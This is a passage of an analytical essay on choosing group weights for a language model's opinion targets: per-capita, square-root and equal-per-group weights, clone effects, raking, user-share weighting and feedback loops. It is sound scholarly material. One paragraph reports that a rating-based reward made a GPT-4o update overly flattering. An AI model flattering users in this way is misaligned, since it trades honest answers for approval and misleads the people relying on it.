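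At the best weights, moving a little weight from one group to another cannot increase the total. One more unit of weight for group g benefits N(g) people by 1/w(g)^r each, so the quantity

N(g) / w(g)^r

must be the same for every group. Solving for the weights gives

w(g) = N(g)^(1/r) / Σ N(h)^(1/r), where the sum runs over all groups h

This is the power family from the first section with a = 1/r. Per-capita weights are best when r = 1 and square-root weights when r = 2. As r increases without limit, the weights approach equality. For two groups with 20 and 80 per cent of the people, the results are:

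| Inequality aversion | Weight of the smaller group | Influence of a person in the smaller group, relative to one in the larger |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1/2 | 6% | 0.25 |
| r = 1 | 20% | 1 |
| r = 2 | 33% | 2 |
| r = 3 | 39% | 2.5 |
| r without limit | 50% | 4 |

Suppose two groups have weights of 20 and 80 per cent, and the larger group has four times as many people. When r = 1, an extra percentage point of weight is worth four times as much to a person in the smaller group. This balances the difference in numbers, so the weights should stay where they are. When r = 2, the extra point is worth 16 times as much, which outweighs the difference in numbers, so the smaller group should get more weight.

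Per-capita weights in a mixture already reflect some concern for people who seldom get their way. With no such concern (r = 0), the model should give only the larger group's answer. Someone who defends a per-capita mixture on welfare grounds therefore cannot object to inequality aversion in principle, and can only dispute how much of it is right. The voting results are different because the larger of two blocs wins every vote even if the weights are proportional. In that setting, per-capita weights follow from benefit that rises linearly.

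The economist Henri Theil derived square-root weights with an argument that suits language models well. As Koriyama and colleagues describe it, he treated a citizen's weight, w, as the chance that parliament responds favourably to a request, so the citizen needs 1/w attempts on average. He then chose the weights that minimise the average number of attempts across all citizens. For a model, 1/w is the average number of times someone must ask a question before an answer matches their own. With groups of 20 and 80 per cent, the average across everyone is 2 under per-capita weights, 1.8 under square-root weights and 2 under equal weights, so the gain from square-root weights is small here. Theil's criterion is the case r = 2.

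No theorem determines r. Its value expresses how much a developer is willing to reduce agreement for many people to increase it for a few. Koriyama and colleagues use the values 1 and 2 only as illustrations.

### Camps of opinion, not nations

The derivation assumes that groups are unanimous, but nations rarely are. When a divided country gains weight, its people don't benefit equally, and those who hold the minority view at home may be worse off.

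People who give the same answer benefit from the same outputs, wherever they live, so the calculation groups people by answer rather than by nationality. If M(y) is the number of people in the reference population who favour answer y, the best target gives y a share proportional to M(y)^(1/r).

In the three-country example, 36 per cent of people say yes and 64 per cent say no. With inequality aversion of r = 2, the best target has 43 per cent yes, and this share approaches 50 per cent as r increases without limit. Equal weights per country give 57 per cent yes, which no value of r can justify, because the smaller camp would get more of the outputs than the larger one. Square-root weights per country give 42 per cent, close to the result for r = 2, but only because yes answers happen to be more common in the smaller countries. If every country were divided 20 to 80, the smaller camp would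 get 20 per cent of the outputs under any country weights, but 33 per cent with r = 2.

Raising the share of small camps also has a drawback, because it boosts fringe groups as well as neglected minorities. With r = 2, an opinion that one person in 1,000 holds would appear in about 3 per cent of outputs. That could be acceptable for a question of taste, but it would be a serious mistake for a question about vaccine safety, so a developer would need some other test to exclude unreasonable answers.

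The argument is also stronger for lasting minorities than for temporary ones. Suppose the public divides 20 to 80 on every question, but different people make up the smaller camp each time, so that everyone is in it a fifth of the time. A model that samples answers in proportion to their support agrees with each person on 68 per cent of outputs (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), while a model that always gives the leading answer agrees with each person on 80 per cent. Nobody is worse off than anyone else in the long run, and raising the smaller camp's share of outputs reduces agreement for everyone.

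A developer who wants to use inequality aversion therefore needs data on individuals across many questions to find out whose opinions a model seldom reflects. Some of these people may live in small nations, and others may be religious minorities or dissenters in very large ones. A nation's size would matter in itself only if people valued hearing their compatriots' views, including those they disagree with. That is possible, but surveys of opinions on tax or euthanasia don't measure it.

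## Which groups should be counted, and what if they are split or overlap?

Equal-per-group weighting needs a list of groups, and two lists can give different targets for the same opinions. In the three-country example, 30 per cent of the largest country's 1,400 million people support the proposal. Suppose the list shows that country as 28 units of 50 million people, with 30 per cent support in each. There are then 30 groups, and the equal-weighted target is

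(28 × 30 + 60 + 80) / 30 = 33 per cent

With three groups it was 57 per cent. The per-capita target is still 36 per cent, because the 28 units together have as many people as the country had.

India has 28 states, so such a list is easy to imagine, but a much smaller split would change the leading answer. Splitting the largest country into two units makes the target exactly 50 per cent, and splitting it into three makes it 46 per cent, so "no" leads. With 28 units, the country's people hold 93 per cent of the weight but make up only 80.5 per cent of the population.

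Square-root weights have the same weakness in a milder form. If a group splits into k equal parts, its weight relative to the other groups is multiplied by

k^(1−a)

where a is the exponent of the power family. For 28 parts this is 28 under equal weights, 5.3 under square-root weights and 1 under per-capita weights. The square-root target falls from 42 to 33 per cent. No other rule based on group size avoids the problem. If splitting must never change a group's total weight, a group of N people must weigh as much as N groups of one person each, which makes weight proportional to N.

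The target depends on where the boundaries are drawn as well as on how many there are. If the largest country appears as four equal units with 30 per cent support in each, the equal-weighted target is 43 per cent. Someone could instead draw three units of 10 million people who all support the proposal, and put the other 1,370 million in a fourth. The target would then be 78 per cent, even though nobody had changed their mind. Real boundaries rarely separate opinions so cleanly, but a developer who chooses among several plausible lists of groups after seeing the survey results can still change the target substantially.

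Per-capita weights also depend on who is included in the reference population. The European Social Survey, for instance, covers people aged 15 and over in private households, so it leaves out children under 15, prisoners and residents of care homes.

### Cloned candidates and split groups

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with candidates. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls standing for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

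Tideman calls a set of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or level with one of them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether a candidate from the set wins or, if none does, which outsider wins. Plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes. The Borda rule fails because clones can help a candidate. It gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so a candidate gains from a clone that every voter ranks just below them. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) labels plurality "clone-negative" and Borda "clone-positive".

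If we treat groups as candidates, equal-per-group weighting is strongly clone-positive, because 28 copies of a country together have 28 times the weight of one. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence even though no one's opinion has changed.

Tideman's own version of the problem also affects language models, because answers can be clones. In the three-country example, 64 per cent of people say no. If the survey offers "no, it costs too much" and "no, it is wrong in principle", and opponents split evenly between them, each gets 32 per cent and "yes" leads with 36 per cent. A model that always gives the leading answer would switch to yes, while a model that samples from the target would still give one of the two negative answers 64 per cent of the time. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved a related result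 for reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*: when a model is fitted in the standard way, adding near-duplicate answers to the data can change its scores considerably. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

A developer could treat groups in the same way, so that similar groups share weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, worked out such weights for the tasks in a benchmark, a set of tests for comparing AI models. The designer chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and tasks that are close together share weight. If the same method were applied to the three-country example, with distance based on opinion, the 28 identical units would share one country's weight and the target would return to about 57 per cent.

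But the method has a drawback even for benchmarks. Suppose three items are close together and a fourth is far away. If two of the three are almost identical, it seems natural to give the distant item half the weight, the pair an eighth each, and the third item a quarter. If the three are equally similar to one another, each should get a sixth. As the three move closer together, the difference between these two arrangements shrinks towards zero, but the third item's weight still jumps between a quarter and a sixth. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore settled for a weaker condition, that adding a near-copy should hardly affect the weights of distant items.

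Choosing a distance measure is harder for human groups. If the measure depends on opinion, Denmark and Norway lose weight whenever they agree, and a country's weight changes from question to question. If it depends on language or history, someone has to decide which languages and histories are close. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also note that benchmark tasks, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment.

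Equal weight per group gives groups a reason to split, because each part then gets a full share. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, according to the protocol in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, Britain and the United States agreed to support original UN membership for two Soviet republics, Ukraine and Belarus. The Soviet Union thus had three votes in the General Assembly. Time's *The Tangled Web* reported the argument that India, then under British rule and also due to have a vote, was no more independent than the 16 Soviet republics. The article expressed doubt that the extra votes would matter in an assembly with so little power. In a target distribution, extra votes would directly increase a group's share. Fifteen UN members now cover the territory of the former Soviet Union, and equal weight per member would give them 7.8 per cent of the target, compared with 0.6 per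 cent if they were a single state.

Per-capita weighting can also double-count, since an annotator with two accounts would count as two people. But individuals are easier to count than groups, and whether two accounts belong to one person is a question of fact.

### States, languages, religions and other units

A defender of equal group weights can choose among several kinds of group, but for each kind someone has to decide where one group ends and another begins.

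| Unit | Who draws the boundary | Whom it divides or lumps together |
|---|---|---|
| States | Governments, when they recognise one another and admit UN members | Divides peoples such as the Kurds; lumps together the many peoples of India or Nigeria |
| Languages | Linguists, standards bodies and governments that declare official languages | Divides bilingual people and neighbours who understand each other; lumps Spaniards with Mexicans |
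| Religions | Religious authorities, census offices and survey designers | Divides nations, families and people with more than one faith; lumps the devout with the nominal |
| Cultural zones | Political scientists, using survey averages and history | Divides minorities that live in several zones; lumps each country's minorities with its majority |
| Demographic categories | Census offices and researchers | Divides people just either side of a cut-off; lumps together people with little in common but an age or income |

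States are practical to count because a list already exists and most surveys follow it. Languages are closer to what a model works with, but if each had equal weight, Papua New Guinea would supply 12 per cent of the target with about 0.1 per cent of the world's people, because it has about 840 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Politics also affects how many languages are counted. Yugoslavia treated Serbo-Croatian as one language, but its successor states now recognise Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, which together would have four times the weight.

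When each religious group gets equal weight, a religion's share depends on how finely the list divides it. If the list has Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and people with no religion, Christians get 20 per cent of the weight. If it separates Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians but leaves the other groups whole, Christians get 43 per cent. Dividing Muslims into Sunni and Shia would change the shares again.

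Cultural zones are meant to group countries by how their people think. The best known come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who placed countries on a map according to their average answers in the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Recent versions show eight zones, including Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe and the English-speaking countries. If each zone had equal weight, those three would supply 37.5 per cent of the target, though they have roughly 11 per cent of the world's people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that the survey's value scales don't allow meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

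Demographic categories are often less neutral than they look. Wightman and colleagues, for example, counted migrants with roots in the Balkans and Eastern Europe as having a "Western" background, but not those from Russia and Turkey. They also left out respondents who gave their gender as "other", because there were too few of them. These decisions are reasonable in a study that compares groups, but with equal group weights they would determine how much each person contributes to the target.

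### How much does country explain?

If people's views depended almost entirely on their country, states might be a natural unit whatever their political status. Wightman and colleagues tested a related idea with the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions, repeating each question 20 times and taking each model's most common answer as its position. The models sometimes refused to answer, and some never answered certain questions.

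Each respondent then received an *alignment score* for each model. For a single question, the distance between the respondent's answer and the model's is divided by the number of points on the answer scale, and the result is subtracted from 1. The overall score is the average over the questions that every model answered. Wightman and colleagues tried to predict these scores from a person's country, from 15 social characteristics such as education, income and religion, and from both together. They tested each prediction on respondents whose data had not been used to fit it.

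Country alone explained 7.3 per cent of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 per cent for the other eight models. This was at least as much as the 15 characteristics explained together. The best predictions used both country and the characteristics, and explained between 27.8 and 42.8 per cent.

Differences in social make-up do not explain the gap between the countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted every national sample to have the same mix of characteristics, the spread of the national averages hardly changed. Sweden had the highest average score and Bulgaria the lowest, a difference of 0.09. The largest gap for any social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants, who scored highest, and Muslims and Orthodox Christians, who scored lowest.

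The results depended a good deal on the choice of questions. Twenty-one of them form a psychological questionnaire on basic values, which asks people how much they resemble someone who, for example, wants to be rich or follows tradition. On these questions, country explained much less for most of the models, and less than the social characteristics did. Researchers already disagree about treating nations as cultural units. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary far more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful centres around which people organise their values. Wightman and colleagues think their results support both sides, depending on whether "values" means only abstract priorities or also opinions on matters such as climate policy.

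The study gives developers a good reason to record opinion country by country, because a European target built only from age, education and religion would miss some differences between countries. But even for Claude Opus 4.6, country left 72 per cent of the variation unexplained, so the results don't support treating a nation as having one opinion. They also don't support giving countries equal weight, since a country can differ sharply from its neighbours and still deserve only weight in proportion to its population.

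An alignment score also measures a person's distance from a model, not the person's opinion. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a country where everyone answers 2 and a country where everyone answers 8 have the same score. This may be part of why country explained so little for Mistral Large, which often chose the middle of the scale. The national divide in opinions could therefore be larger or smaller than the divide in scores.

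The percentages might have been different with population weights, which Wightman and colleagues left out so that large countries would not drive the results. Each country instead counted roughly in proportion to its number of interviews, from 685 in Cyprus to 2,865 in Italy, and Greece counted for more than Germany. The models answered only in English and in multiple-choice form, and the study provides little evidence about countries outside Europe, where national differences might be larger.

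### People who belong to several groups

A person belongs to several groups at once, by country, language, age and perhaps religion, but the mixture formula from the first section requires groups that don't overlap.

Consider 1,000 people who differ in age and faith:

| Cell | People | Support (%) | People interviewed | Weighted total after raking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, majority faith | 200 | 60 | 250 | 240 |
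| Young, minority faith | 100 | 80 | 250 | 60 |
| Older, majority faith | 600 | 30 | 250 | 560 |
| Older, minority faith | 100 | 50 | 250 | 140 |

Overall, 43 per cent of the 1,000 people support the proposal. Suppose a developer lists three groups: young people, members of the minority faith, and everyone else. The groups have 300, 200 and 600 members, which adds up to 1,100 because 100 people are both young and members of the minority faith. Weighting the groups by size gives 46 per cent support, three points too high. Weighting them equally gives 54 per cent, and a young member of the minority faith has five times the influence of an older member of the majority.

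The simplest way to avoid double counting is to use the four cells in the table as the groups, so that each person belongs to only one. Weighting the cells by size gives the correct 43 per cent. Weighting them equally gives 55 per cent, but that figure still depends on the choice of groups and would change if the developer also divided people by gender or income.

Narrow cells also leave few people in each. Dividing the European Social Survey's respondents by 30 countries, two genders, five generations, four levels of education and three religious groups would produce 3,600 cells, with an average of 14 people each. If half of a cell's members give an answer, the margin of error with 14 interviews is about 26 percentage points. Wightman and colleagues did not report results for combinations of a country and a social group with fewer than 30 respondents, and even with 30 the margin is 18 points.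 Giving each cell equal weight makes this worse. If a survey of 1,000 people has four cells and one has only 10 people, those 10 get a quarter of the weight. By Kish's formula, the survey is then only as precise as 147 equally weighted interviews.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest *partial pooling*, which combines a small cell's own result with that of a broader group. In a typical version, if support usually varies by about 10 points between cells, half of the estimate for a cell with 25 respondents comes from its own answers and half from the broader group. For a cell with 100 respondents, 80 per cent comes from its own answers. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it can make small groups look more like everyone else than they are, which is a problem if the developer created the cells to find out how they differ.

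**Raking.** Developers often know how many people are young and how many belong to each faith, but not how many young people belong to each faith. *Raking* adjusts a sample until it matches the known total for each attribute. In the table, the researchers interviewed 250 people from each cell, although only 30 per cent of the population is young and 20 per cent belongs to the minority faith. They first multiply the weights of young respondents by 0.6 and those of older ones by 1.4, which corrects the age totals. They then correct the faith totals by multiplying the weights of the majority faith by 1.6 and those of the minority by 0.4. The age totals remain correct here, but in most samples the second step would change them, and the researchers would repeat both steps until both sets of totals matched.

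The raked sample has 60 young members of the minority faith instead of 100, yet it gives exactly the correct 43 per cent support. The errors cancel because, in this example, being young adds 30 points to support whatever a person's faith, and belonging to the minority adds 20 points at any age. If only 40 per cent of the young minority supported the proposal, the true figure would be 39 per cent and raking would give 41.

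In the European study, predictions that added up the effects of each characteristic did nearly as well as more flexible ones that allowed for combinations. This is encouraging for raking, but the result concerns alignment scores and may not hold for every survey question.

A developer who uses raking still has to choose the totals. They could match the population, at 30 per cent young and 20 per cent minority, or give each age group and each faith half of the weight, which leads to 55 per cent support in this example. The developer also needs a rule for people with two answers to one question, such as the many Japanese who take part in both Shinto and Buddhist rites. Splitting such a person's weight equally between the two religions ensures that they still count once.

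A developer can also nest the weights, giving each large region the same weight and sharing it equally among the people in that region. With the six world regions from the second section, India would supply about 5 per cent of the target. A person in Oceania would have about 100 times the influence of a person in Asia. That is far less than the ratio when every state has equal weight, which gives a person in Tuvalu 158,000 times the influence of a person in India. Splitting India into 28 units would change nothing, because together they would still have India's share of Asia's weight.

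The regional boundaries would still matter. In that list, Northern America is separate from Latin America and has 16.7 per cent of the weight. If the two formed a single region, as in many atlases, Northern America would have 7.3 per cent. Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to repeat an analysis under other plausible groupings where they can. For a nested target, that means computing it with both lists of regions and publishing both results if they differ.

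## Should weights follow who uses the model?

User-share weighting counts every user once, so the target stays the same whether a developer groups users by state, language or religion, or doesn't group them at all. It resembles per-capita weighting in this respect, but it counts only people who use the model.

### Why users might have a special claim

A developer might reasonably be accountable mainly to its users, as a newspaper is to its readers and a club is to its members. Only users receive the model's advice on questions such as whether to lend money to a brother or how strictly to bring up a child, and they may act on it.

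Developers also have much of the data already. Users rate answers, and their conversations contain questions that no survey has included. Developers can also interview users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews with users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries and 70 languages.

The argument from service has a gap. If users are satisfied when the answer matches their own view, a model that always gives the most common answer satisfies more of them than one that samples in proportion to user shares, as in the earlier example of a public that divides 20 to 80. A model that adopts each user's own perspective satisfies everyone. A company that only wants to please its users would therefore choose steerable pluralism, or the most common answer where steering isn't possible.

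User-share weights make more sense as a way to be fair to users when the model doesn't know who is asking. But this justification applies the argument for per-capita weights to a smaller population, and its defenders have to explain why fairness should cover only people who have an account.

### How use compares with population

The United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of Claude use in 2025, according to Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of usage studies (Wanyoike 2026, *Where people use Claude AI the most*). The table compares the five leading countries' shares of use, and China's position, with their shares of world population in 2026.

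| Country | Share of Claude use (%) | Share of the world's people (%) | Use share divided by population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| India | 7.2 | 17.8 | 0.4 |
| Brazil | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| South Korea | 3.7 | 0.6 | about 6 |
| China | Claude not offered | 17.0 | 0 |

The last column is each country's user-share weight divided by its per-capita weight. Under user-share weighting, an American would have about 13 times the influence of an Indian. If Americans' support for a proposal were 20 points higher than everyone else's, switching from per-capita to user-share weights would raise the target by about 3.5 points.

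A country can rank high in total use but low in use per person. In November 2025, India had 5.8 per cent of Claude use, second only to the United States, according to a brief by Anthropic. In use per working-age person, India ranked 101st of 116 countries. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) notes that it ranked 98th in the next edition.

Anthropic's newer editions emphasise use per head, with an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population (Anthropic, 2026). In the June 2026 update, Australia led with 6.40, while Brazil had 0.96, Mexico 0.63 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Under user-share weights, a working-age Australian would have about 46 times the influence of a working-age Haitian.

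A country with an index of 1 probably has a share of use about one and a half times its share of the world's working-age people. Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest* puts the United States' index at 3.62 in 2025. Dividing the country's 21.6 per cent share of use by 3.62 gives a population share of 6.0 per cent, but Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's working-age people. India's index of 0.27, from Anthropic's 2025 report, implies a share that is too high by a similar factor. The likely reason is that the index leaves out countries where Claude is unavailable or little used, which together have about a third of the world's working-age people. This would explain how Brazil can score just below 1 and still gain weight in the table.

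OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes less about total use by country. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, ranks countries by messages per person and omits those where the company doesn't operate, but doesn't give any country's share of all messages. ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users in India in February, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) counted more than 1 billion users worldwide in August. These figures suggest that India had about a tenth of the users, or somewhat more if its numbers kept growing between February and August. That is well below its share of the world's population, but above its share of Claude use.

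A developer must also decide whether to count people or their conversations or messages. Anthropic's usage shares count conversations, so a person who has 50 conversations counts 50 times. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that users send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Counting messages would therefore give more weight to established users than to newcomers, even within one country.

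OpenAI and Anthropic describe different trends. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. It argues that the gap between countries is narrowing, partly because several Latin American countries have risen in its ranking, but a rise in rank doesn't show how far the gap in use has closed. Anthropic (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted Claude use rose from 45 to 48 per cent between its January and March reports. Because this figure is adjusted for population, it differs from those countries' share of all conversations.

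### The people left out

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin defended the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A group can't settle its own membership by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote on that. Goodin argued that giving a say only to those the decision actually affects is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and therefore on who takes part. He concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a say in everything.

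User-share weighting is circular in the same way, because a model's answers help determine who wants to use it. It also leaves out people whom the answers reach indirectly. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that written work such as documents and presentations accounted for about a third of Claude conversations. Much of this writing presumably has other readers, such as colleagues, customers and pupils. If a teacher uses a model to prepare a lesson on religion, the opinions in the lesson reach 30 children who never chose the model.

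Users may still have more at stake than anyone else. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's influence should be proportional to their stakes. By that standard, if 1 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people are users and everyone has the same stake, users should have 12 per cent of the total weight. If each user has five times as much at stake as a non-user, they should have 41 per cent, and at ten times, 58 per cent. User-share weighting gives users all the weight, which is right only if non-users have no stake.

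Leaving out non-users would be easier to justify if they had all chosen not to use the product. Some have, but Anthropic finds that use per head rises strongly with national income, and its brief on India names income, digital infrastructure and awareness as barriers. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Other non-users speak languages that the models handle badly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service in China, so the zero for China in the table doesn't measure demand. A developer who withdraws from a country and then weights by use also removes that country's people from the target, perhaps without meaning to.

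Users can also be unusual within their own country. Four Indian states and territories (Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi) supply 52 per cent of the country's Claude use but have only about a fifth of its people. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes Indian users as noticeably younger than the global average and still more often men. OpenAI estimates from first names that women now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide, but only 12 per cent of the 9,700 regular Claude users in Anthropic's survey were women. The respondents may not be representative of all Claude users, but a developer who relied on them would give men seven times the weight of women.

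### How votes and ratings become weights

Opinions are often weighted roughly by each group's share of users without anyone having decided to do so. One example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by scores, which are fitted so that the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

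Each vote counts once, so a group's weight in the ranking is its share of the votes. Suppose 60 per cent of one group's votes and 30 per cent of another's favour model A over model B. If the first group casts 70 per cent of all votes, A wins 51 per cent of the contests and ranks higher. If the groups cast equal numbers of votes, A wins 45 per cent and ranks lower. This change in vote shares alone moves A from about 7 points ahead to 35 points behind on Arena's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

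*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's early voters, about 90,000 people who had cast 240,000 votes. Their questions came in more than 100 languages, but 77 per cent were in English and 5 per cent in Chinese. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. The site has since grown much larger and its present voters may differ, but visitors still decide for themselves whether to vote and don't have to say where they live or what they believe.

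These votes affect people who have never heard of the site, because developers use the rankings to choose and advertise models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a developer releases whichever version scores best, the voters' mix of opinions helps shape the answers everyone else receives.

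Ratings inside a product have a similar effect. If one group rates one answer in 25 and another rates one in 100, the first supplies 80 per cent of the ratings even when both use the model equally. In 2025 OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering, and thought the new reward had probably contributed. Ratings record what pleases people at the moment they click, so they may not reflect considered opinion even when the raters are representative. They seem more useful for judging whether an answer is clear than for deciding what position it should take on a question such as euthanasia.

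A developer could reweight conversations to match the population. On the 2025 figures for Claude, each Indian conversation would count about 2.5 times and each American one about 0.2 times. This corrects the national totals, but it assumes that Indian users think like other Indians, and the concentration of use in four places suggests that many don't. It also can't give China its 17 per cent of the weight, because there are no Chinese conversations to reweight. For contested opinions, a survey that reaches non-users is a safer source than usage logs, however they are weighted.

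### When the answers change who uses the model

User shares can also change in response to the target they determine. Suppose two groups hold opposite opinions and supply 60 and 40 per cent of use. The model samples from a target that matches these shares, so it agrees with the larger group 60 per cent of the time and with the smaller group 40 per cent. Now suppose that each group's use is multiplied by how often the model agrees with it. Out of every 100 conversations, the larger group's 60 become 36 and the smaller group's 40 become 16, so the larger group has 36/52, or 69 per cent, of what remains. If x is its share in one round, its share in the next is

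x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

The developer updates the target and the process repeats. Over three rounds, the larger group's share rises from 60 per cent to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind and the developer has only adjusted the target to match the users.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) established the formal result behind this example in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, each group keeps a fraction of its current users and gains newcomers, and that fraction falls as the system makes more errors for the group. They showed that training to minimise the average error across current users can make a small initial disadvantage grow, even if the system starts out fair. They propose limiting the error for the worst-served users instead, which a developer can do without knowing users' groups. This approach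 made minority users more satisfied in an experiment with a text-completion tool.

The speed of the example comes from its assumptions, which the table varies one at a time.

| Assumption | Larger group's share after one, two and three rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Target follows user shares, use follows agreement | 69, 84, 96 |
| Only a tenth of use depends on agreement | 61, 61, 62 |
| Target stays at 60 and 40 | 69, 77, 84 |
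| Target stays at 50 and 50 | 60, 60, 60 |
| 25 newcomers from each group join every round, for every 100 users at the start | 60, 60, 60 |

The pace depends mostly on how sensitive use is to agreement. The second row multiplies a group's use by 0.9 plus a tenth of the rate of agreement, and the larger group would then need almost 50 rounds to reach 96 per cent. The original example also has total use falling by nearly four fifths in three rounds, which few companies would accept without changing something. A model that always gave the leading answer would lose the smaller group in a single round, while one that adopted each user's perspective would lose nobody.

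There is little evidence that poor fit drives users away. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, or 4 points after adjusting for task, model and country. They may have learned to use Claude better, or those who did badly may have given up. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who left. The finding also concerns success at tasks, not whether users and the model agree on matters of opinion.

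Most use of AI models probably depends little on the models' opinions. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude's website and app in February 2026, and someone who wants help fixing a program has no reason to leave over the model's view of taxation. ChatGPT's rapid growth in Africa and Asia also suggests that price, access and usefulness currently matter more than any disagreement with the model's views. For general-purpose products, the second row is therefore probably closer to the truth than the first, although the loop could be stronger for a model that people consult mainly about religion or politics.

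A developer can't measure the effect from usage logs alone, because the logs don't cover the people who stayed away. It would have to survey former users and people who never signed up, and could ask their opinions on the contested questions in the same survey.

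## What weights do training and testing use, and what have experiments found?

A developer who never chooses group weights still applies some, because the weights depend on who wrote the training text, who rated the answers and how a benchmark averages its scores. Votes on public ranking sites, described in the previous section, are one example. A few researchers have set weights deliberately, and their experiments give some idea of how much the choice matters.

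### Weights that nobody chose

Language models learn first from text, much of it from the web, where some languages are far more common than others. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, classes more than 40 per cent of its pages as English and about 0.2 per cent as Hindi, although Hindi has some 600 million speakers. These shares aren't strictly group weights, because many pages express no opinion and a model can learn about Indian opinion from English text. But if a user names no country, views that are common in the text probably have a better chance of appearing in the answer.

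The imbalance may also affect how accurately models predict opinions in each country. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had nine openly available models predict how people in 59 countries answer World Values Survey questions. The predictions were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. Wealthy countries differ from others in many ways, so this correlation can't isolate the effect of training text. Jian and colleagues also tested versions of a Llama 2 model trained on extra text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Accuracy improved for speakers of the added languages, but unevenly.

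When a model is trained on human ratings, a group's weight is roughly its share of the comparisons, so people who rate more answers count for more. A person's weight also depends on how developers turn ratings into comparisons. In PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset of conversations with language models, participants score several answers to the same message. Four answers with different scores produce six pairs, while two produce only one. A tie produces none, so the judgment that two answers are equally good has no influence.

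A dataset can include many countries and still weight them unevenly. PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) counted 1,394 with usable ratings, of whom 230 belonged to a sample meant to represent the American public. The United States therefore supplied at least 16 per cent of these raters, nearly four times its share of the world's population.

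Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. If each country had equal weight, France and Italy would together have 40 per cent of the weight but only about 6 per cent of the five countries' combined population. India would have 20 per cent of the weight and 68 per cent of the population. Reweighting these five countries could not give any weight to people in China, Indonesia or anywhere in Africa.

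Benchmarks also use weights. Jian and colleagues average a model's accuracy over demographic groups within each country and then over countries, so every country has equal weight. Suppose a model scores 0.60 for India and China and 0.70 for 57 other countries. Its average over countries is 0.697, but if half of the people covered live in India and China, its average over people is 0.65. A developer can raise the average over countries as much by improving the model's accuracy for two small countries as by improving it by the same amount for India and China.

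Wu and colleagues use GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Here the default is instead to count each pair of a country and a question once. The 28,763 pairs come from 2,088 questions and 131 countries, so the average question has data from about 14 countries. A country's weight depends on how many of the questions pollsters asked there, and countries that Wu and colleagues class as low-resource supply less than 18 per cent of the pairs.

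### Weighting raters by their chance of joining a panel

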